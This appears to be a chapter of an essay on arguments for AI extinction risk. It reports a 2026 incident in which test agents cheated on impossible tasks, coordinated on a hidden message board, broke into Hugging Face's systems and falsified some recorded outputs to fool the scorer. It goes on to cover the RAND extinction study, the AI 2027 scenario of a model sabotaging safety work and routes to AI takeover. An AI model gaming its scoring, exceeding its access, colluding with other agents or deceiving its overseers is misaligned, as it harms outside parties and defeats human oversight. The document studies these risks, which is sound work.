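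Some agents put getting information for the others ahead of their own survival, and deliberately risked or ended their own runs to do it. One that thought it could no longer pass wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Bostrom had allowed for this in software that can copy itself. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training.

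### Where the objective went wrong

If the objective was misspecified, the error was in the scoring and the earlier training. The written instruction had no obvious error. It named the only flaw the agents were allowed to use, and it plainly did not permit an attack on another company.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. Financiarul reports that an agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, an agent that gives up gets 0, while one that cheats with a 10 per cent chance of success gets 0.1 on average. If getting caught scored −1 instead, cheating would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and giving up would be better. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

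It can't be the whole explanation, because an evaluation measures a model and doesn't normally retrain it. The agents must already have tended to pursue scores this way. Training is a plausible source of that tendency, since OpenAI has evidence that cheating increased and was reinforced during it, though the company says only that the training may have contributed.

Many of the tasks also left agents no legitimate way to pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that did unusually large amounts of reasoning on their tasks drove most of the incident. As with optimisation pressure in the Goldilocks theorem, more effort helps when a task has a legitimate solution, but an agent can pass an impossible task only by illegitimate means. OpenAI now plans to reward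 agents for recognising that a task is broken and asking for help or stopping.

Only some of the harm was a side effect. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy activity by agents in training knocked out a service that OpenAI's researchers use. That outage was a side effect, because no agent needed it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a means to an end, as killing the engineers would be for the bottle factory. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face and nothing to gain from damaging it, but they did intend to get into its systems.

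### What the agents knew

In July, before the fuller investigations, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. If that account is right, the intrusion might be what Google DeepMind's researchers call a mistake, in which an agent doesn't know it is causing harm.

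The chains of thought contradict the first part of this. Wijk and colleagues found no agent in a sample of them that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many wrote that it wasn't. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Only a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

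These agents understood a well-worded instruction and broke it anyway. This is a problem for the objection from common sense, especially Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's version, which relies on language models' grasp of morality.

Yet the agents' scruples sometimes affected what they did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another could have deleted or rebooted Hugging Face's machines but did not because of the ethical risks, though it kept using access it should not have had. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. An agent that gave people's interests no weight would have had no reason to show this restraint.

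The agents' scruples were easy to override. OpenAI describes an agent that paused on the grounds that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

The incident therefore partly answers Thorstad's question about how large the misalignment would be. The agents did something that would have been a serious crime if people had done it, but their misalignment was much smaller than indifference to human life. Nobody knows how the agents would have weighed a greater harm, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation.

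The agents also tried to disguise what they were doing. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had deliberately falsified the recorded output of some actions. All the examples they found were small tests. The agents usually aimed to fool the automatic scorer and seldom wrote about hiding from people.

That last finding would be comforting if the evidence for it were stronger. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also could not question the internal model responsible for most of the activity.

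### How people stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before Hugging Face was involved. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The people who led the response to the early July outage didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and by 8 July agents had made a new one.

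Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, though not because anyone had discovered the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came only on 19 July. By then its agents had moved on to the company's internal network, and that day they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

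Ending runs and revoking access both worked. Some agents noticed they had lost access and waited for it to return. One looked for a way to replace an expired credential, found none and waited too. Another posted on the message board that the credential no longer worked. This is far from the determined resistance to correction that step 5 describes, but an agent that thinks a service is temporarily down isn't knowingly accepting a human decision to stop it.

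Detecting the agents' activity was harder than stopping it. OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. These results come from OpenAI's own tests of its safeguards, made after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary measures would have made a large difference.

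### A warning or a lapse

Security specialists had good reason to see the Hugging Face breach as a familiar kind of failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had given agents a hacking test, set many of them tasks that may have been impossible, turned off some safeguards and put them in an environment that leaked, so it was unsurprising that something went wrong. People found the problem, stopped it and began repairing the faults, much as LeCun expects engineers to do with AI in general.

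The other reading is that the intrusion was a small instance of the mechanism in the paperclip story. The agents had a narrow task that gave them no reason to dislike anyone, but they took control of other people's property because it might help, and they knew that nobody wanted them to. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training in response. One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but over the summer came to see models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks as the cause.

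Both readings may be true, because a system can be misaligned and badly contained at the same time. Better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats if weak containment was the main problem. But if training keeps producing agents that break rules they understand, containment has to improve as fast as the agents do. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security controls alone will be enough.

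Evidence from later in 2026 makes it less plausible that the intrusion was a single lapse. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. California also uses the facts to support the containment reading. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment.

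The complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run reached an external chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, detection had become much faster since July, and the delay now came after detection, in deciding to stop the run.

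Other companies have had similar trouble. SC Media reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during an evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before its removal. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of the most serious ones.

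None of this shows how often trained systems turn to harmful shortcuts. People remember the boat and the Hugging Face attack because they are striking, and they are not a representative sample. Even within the July test, the proportion that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. About 700 out of tens of thousands took part. But among the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent joined, so many of the others may have stayed out only because they never found it.

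Compared with the boat, the July agents understood much more of what people wanted, did real damage, and ran for days before their developer noticed. If the extinction argument is right, we should expect this kind of change as systems become more capable. What the agents did still fell far short of step 6. They took data and computer access, but the people at Hugging Face still controlled the systems the agents were using, so they were able to lock the agents out.

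## The RAND study of how an AI could cause extinction

To kill everyone, an AI would have to do much more than the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how an AI might do this. The researchers assumed that the AI was hostile and asked only whether it could succeed.

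Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate change to the climate. They considered only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation.

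The RAND researchers assumed the AI was hostile, so they could set aside the dispute about what goals an AI would have and test step 6, the step from great harm to extinction, almost on its own.

### Nuclear war, disease and climate

The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war: a government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons. The number of warheads limits the damage in all three cases.

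The researchers could not tell whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. An engineered pandemic might be much deadlier than any natural one. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too to cause extinction.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Deliberate warming with much more potent greenhouse gases might leave them nowhere to go, and the researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. But they were unsure what part AI would play. Whoever attempted it would have to hide a very large industrial operation from international monitors.

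The nuclear finding is the firmest of the three because it depends on physical quantities that an AI, however intelligent, couldn't change without building more weapons. The other two depend on what an AI could organise and conceal, which is hard for people to judge when the AI is more capable than they are.

### Why catastrophes leave survivors

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

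Scattered survivors are also hard to eliminate. Suppose 100 isolated groups remain after the first disaster, and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that it destroys all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

The calculation fails if one cause affects every group at once, such as a planet too hot for crops. Survivors might also die out later. The RAND researchers note that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover in good conditions.

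### The four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plan in time
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

In their view, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, though Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed limited forms of the second and third, since they took over other people's computers and falsified some records. They had no objective of killing anyone, and they depended on people for electricity and hardware.

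The first requirement seems to contradict the argument from an everyday goal. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But the passage The Sociable quotes from the report limits this conclusion to the study's three scenarios. The paper *Extinction of the human species* also allows for extinction through accidents with new technology, including damage that makes the environment uninhabitable.

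An AI with an everyday goal could also come to meet the first requirement. If the paperclip machine decided that killing everyone was the best way to protect its factories, it would have the same plan as RAND's hostile AI and face the same obstacles. It could also kill people without aiming to, by taking the land or energy they depend on or by changing the climate. It wouldn't need to hunt for survivors, because it would be changing conditions everywhere. RAND's three scenarios don't include this route.

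### Control first and extinction later

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that they considered events in the wrong order, because those who seize power rarely begin by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. By the same logic, an AI would need to kill only enough people to end resistance, and might avoid even that by manipulating what people believe or paying them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

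A reader objected that RAND had deliberately restricted its study to means of extinction, and that the critics should name another strategy an AI could use. The objection is fair, because claims about unspecified methods are hard to test. But the point about the order of events doesn't depend on an unusual weapon. Secrecy was a major obstacle in the climate scenario, and an AI that people could no longer stop would not need it.

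The Rotterdam example shows how few deaths it may take to gain control of a country, but not that the new ruler will then kill everyone. In the discussion below the article, its author cites historical genocides as evidence that a ruler can destroy a population it controls. A ruler would still need a reason to do so, and human rulers usually need living subjects to grow food and run factories. Whether an AI would kill everyone therefore depends on whether it needs people and whether its activities are compatible with human life.

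### Thirteen doublings

An AI that kept expanding its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable through heat alone. The following calculation is a rough illustration using round figures, not a result from RAND or its critics. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, which is 8,700 times as much. If energy use keeps doubling, the number of doublings needed to match the sunlight is:

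log₂(174,000/20) = log₂(8,700) ≈ 13.1

Thirteen doublings take 390 years if each takes 30 years, and 13 years if each takes one. The starting point matters less than the doubling time. An AI that began with one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, would need about 27 doublings.

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and reflects the rest. Its temperature stays steady when it radiates as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds *P* terawatts of heat and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvin, or 15°C, then:

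warming ≈ 288 × ((1 + *P*/122,000)^(1/4) − 1)

| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of the sunlight reaching the Earth | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 0.7% | 0.8°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 12% | 11°C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 94% | 68°C |

The formula leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, so it gives only the rough scale of the effect. It also assumes the energy comes from nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the light they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. However, they would compete with crops for land.

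Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings of energy use. After six doublings, waste heat has warmed the planet by less than one degree, but after ten the total is 11 degrees. If energy use doubled every year, people who waited for obvious warming would have only a few years to act.

This outcome is physically possible, but growth might stop before reaching it. Mines, factories and power stations would all have to expand together. An AI might also stop expanding on Earth because its own machines need cooling, though many machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and crops. Above all, people would have to be unable to stop an expansion happening all around them. This route therefore makes step 6 much easier only if people have already lost any ability to correct the system (step 5).

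### Room for people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky disputes the common argument that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone because it would have the whole solar system to use. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up only that fraction to leave a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to hand over the money.

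Trade might not save people either. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one. Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both parties go on existing. It doesn't show that people could offer a superintelligence more than it could make for itself with their sunlight. Similarly, once cars replaced horses, a horse's work wasn't always worth the cost of its feed.

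The same figures show how little energy it would take to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. If crops turn only 1 per cent of sunlight into food, that takes 80 terawatts, or about one part in 2,000 of the light that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could easily provide this, but he doesn't believe developers know how to build one that would. Because so little energy is needed, Thorstad's question about how large the misalignment would be matters more here than the size of the solar system.

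### Power, chips and repair

An AI that killed everyone too early would also destroy itself. The RAND researchers say that the infrastructure AI currently relies on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The machines would then stop producing waste heat. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this and keep people alive for as long as it needed them, even if it cared only about paperclips.

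*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist. Cotra calls systems "self-sufficient AI" if they could maintain themselves and keep growing after every human died. They would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and build and repair the robots that work there. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a requirement for full extinction and thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of that happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

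Cotra believes that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI would quickly make them more useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move precisely, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere.

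Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million during the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. Going from 10 million to 100 million would take only about four years, so most of their disagreement is about whether existing robots are good enough for the doubling to have begun.

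Lee's other doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a very capable system could learn the rest by trial and error. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on abilities that AI would have to demonstrate in real factories.

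An AI could also rely on people to do physical work. Cotra suggests that about a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces might be enough to sustain a population of AIs. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because workers would have to be near the machines. If a robot gets stuck in a mine in Chile, for example, someone in Chile has to free it. He expects this arrangement to become possible at least a decade before AIs are fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. Humans could then lose power without going extinct, because the AI would still have a strong reason to keep millions of them alive.

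Robotics could end that dependence, and could make an AI more dangerous even before it does. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

### Warning signs and restraint

RAND's four requirements suggest warning signs, such as AI systems that control weapons or chemical plants, deceive their operators, or run factories without staff. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at skills such as long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

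Governments may not recognise the signs of a loss of control over AI in time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says there is no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would give the best warning. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and AI models may behave differently when tested. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) instead derive three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

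Alvin Moon, who worked on both the extinction report and the ecology paper, has also studied a slower danger with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes how people might hand over decisions for convenience until AI has shaped all the options they choose from. There might be no dramatic moment when they lose control. Monitors who looked only for preparations to kill people would miss this gradual loss of control.

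Vermeer doesn't think the possibility of extinction justifies shutting down AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would instead reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, which would all be useful even if AI never became hostile. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible.

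Vermeer's case against a shutdown depends on how one weighs AI's benefits against the danger, which his team's study of weapons, disease and climate did not measure. His first three measures would make a deliberate attack harder but would do little to stop an AI that had already escaped human control from expanding its industry. Only the safety research would directly address that danger, and it would have to succeed before people lost the ability to intervene.

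## The AI 2027 forecast and the argument's assumptions about time

The time available for safety research depends on when superintelligence arrives, how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and whether methods for controlling such systems are ready by then. Any one of these can turn out badly even if the others do not, though people often group all three under "timelines".

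Step 1 of the argument, that people will build a superintelligence, doesn't depend on a particular date. Step 5, that people will not be able to correct the system in time, depends on the speed of the final stage of AI development and on the state of safety methods. Step 3 also depends on these, since better methods might produce an objective that omits less. The arrival date matters most to step 7, because it determines how soon a slowdown would have to begin.

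AI that reaches human level later can be just as dangerous if it then improves quickly. Suppose researchers need four years of work on nearly superhuman systems before they can control superhuman ones, because weaker systems don't have the same faults. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and takes six years to go far beyond it, researchers finish with two years to spare. If it reaches human level in 2049 and takes one year, they are three years short. The 20 extra years would help only if researchers could do much of the work on weaker systems, or if governments used the time to prepare.

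### From automated coding to superintelligence

A well-known forecast of a fast last stretch is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be especially good at AI research. The models pass four milestones in nine months:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
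|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far outperform the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outperform the best human at every intellectual task | December 2027 |

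For each step, Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated how long people would need to make the software improvements without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, the speed-up rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Five years of human research would take six months at a speed-up of 10, and about five weeks at 50.

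These speed-ups are small relative to the size of the AI workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million coders. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still take time to run and Agent-3 is not yet good at deciding which ones are worth running.

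The speed-up also applies only to algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. About half of ordinary AI progress comes from adding more chips, and that half continues at its usual pace. A tenfold speed-up in algorithms therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If people would exhaust a line of research in ten years, AIs working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in about five weeks. A large speed-up therefore leads to superintelligence only if there is enough left to discover.

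### Why safety falls behind in the scenario

OpenBrain's researchers can't check what goals training has given their models. They reward the models for succeeding at hard tasks, and can tell honest answers from merely convincing ones only when they can verify them. Training leaves the next model, Agent-4, with the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats everything else as an unwelcome constraint. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the problem comes from training rather than from a careless instruction.

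As a best guess, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also describe Agent-4 as having practically no concern for what people want, and they compare this to how most people regard insects. Thorstad's question about how large the misalignment would be applies here too.

AI 2027 also guesses that Agent-3 no longer reasons in words. A word or word fragment carries about 17 bits of information, whereas a model can pass thousands of numbers between its internal layers. Reasoning in those numbers makes Agent-3 more capable, but it prevents researchers from reading its chain of thought, as investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. AI 2027 says that if the models that automate AI research still reason mostly in plain English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more hopeful.

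In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 does a year's worth of algorithms research every week by September 2027. It does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it has been secretly sabotaging those tasks. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, which at Agent-4's pace equals more than eight years of ordinary algorithms research.

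The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and the AIs eventually kill humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people remain in control.

### How the forecast has held up

The authors chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, meaning he thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after then. The authors also thought the progress they described for 2027 might happen up to five times faster or slower.

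The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress forecast for the 21 months between AI 2027's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, which moves the start of the last stretch to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so it moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

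The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. AI also sped up research less than AI 2027 had predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The authors graded their own predictions, and their choices affected the result. Coding time horizons were growing at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the originally published curve, which contained an error, but at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a corrected curve. Averaging all the predictions individually, rather than by category, would have raised the overall figure from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent.

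One of AI 2027's errors was to predict that OpenBrain's competitors would be three to nine months behind, when the leading American companies turned out to be at most about two months apart. The smaller gap is bad news for safety because a company that wanted to stop and investigate a worrying model would have less time before a rival overtook it.

The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed back the median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. They later adopted a new milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he and his colleagues switched to a new version of METR's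 measurements. A later update from AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again.

A forecast whose median moves by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a policy that works only if superintelligence arrives in a particular year, even though revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the scenario's last stretch dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain why it might not. People usually make the easiest discoveries first, so a better machine may face a harder problem when it designs its successor. Progress speeds up by itself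 only if each doubling of research output brings the next one sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, express this condition using algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Let *E* be the percentage by which research speeds up when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If *E* doesn't change, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

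| *E* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *E* is 1.5, infinitely many doublings take only about 41 months in total. Nothing real grows without limit, so *E* would have to fall at some point, and the danger depends on how capable AI would be by then.

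Past discoveries contribute to *E* by making later ones easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this contribution has been well below 1, so they need ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. AI adds a second contribution, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Good's explosion depends on whether the two contributions add up to more than 1.

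### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so keeping up the pace of progress through another doubling of efficiency takes about twice the effort. For AI to supply all of that extra effort, each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

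The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

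Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of research by the same amount.

At 9 per cent per point, a doubling of efficiency increases research effort by just under half. The feedback would speed up research, but progress would still slow down without more people and chips. However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two of the same researchers, calls the estimate "very loose" and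 says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, 50 on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times faster reduces the total to 55 hours, and making it 100 times faster reduces it to 50.5. No further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50.

AI might also get much better only at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and making code run faster. Such a model could transform AI research without being able to run a mine or a chip factory, so it would not be a superintelligence and would still need people to keep it running. But revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips, which could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not.

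### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's time horizons measure progress more directly. According to *AI 2027*, the length of the coding tasks that models could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. By 2026 the best models were reaching the limit of METR's tasks, which can't reliably measure a horizon above about 16 hours.

If the trend continues, the time from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours depends on the number of doublings:

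log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and 24 months if each takes seven. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower.

The starting point is uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to interpret because of cheating, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. That range spans three doublings, or a year of progress at the faster rate. The rate could also change. Slower growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time, while AI's help with research would shorten it.

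A 50 per cent time horizon doesn't show how well a model does on much longer tasks. Suppose a model completes 16-hour tasks half the time. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour, as the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed, it will complete a 167-hour task about once in 1,400 attempts. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* discusses a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the model gets further into a task. With the steepest fall in Hamilton's range, the model would complete the 167-hour task about once in 17 attempts. Both assumptions about the risk of failure may fit METR's data equally well.

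Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate AI research, either. AI Futures Project has used two models to estimate the horizon to expect at the end of 2026 if progress is keeping pace with *AI 2027*. At an 80 per cent success rate, the older model gives about three working weeks and the newer one about a year. The same measured horizon could therefore be on schedule under one model and far behind under the other.

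### The case for slower progress

Many AI researchers have given a much later date. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was a demanding standard because it included physical as well as intellectual work. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the group's 2022 survey, the date was 2060.

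LeCun doubts that language models can ever reach human-level intelligence. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post responding to the scenario, predicts that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. By contrast, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

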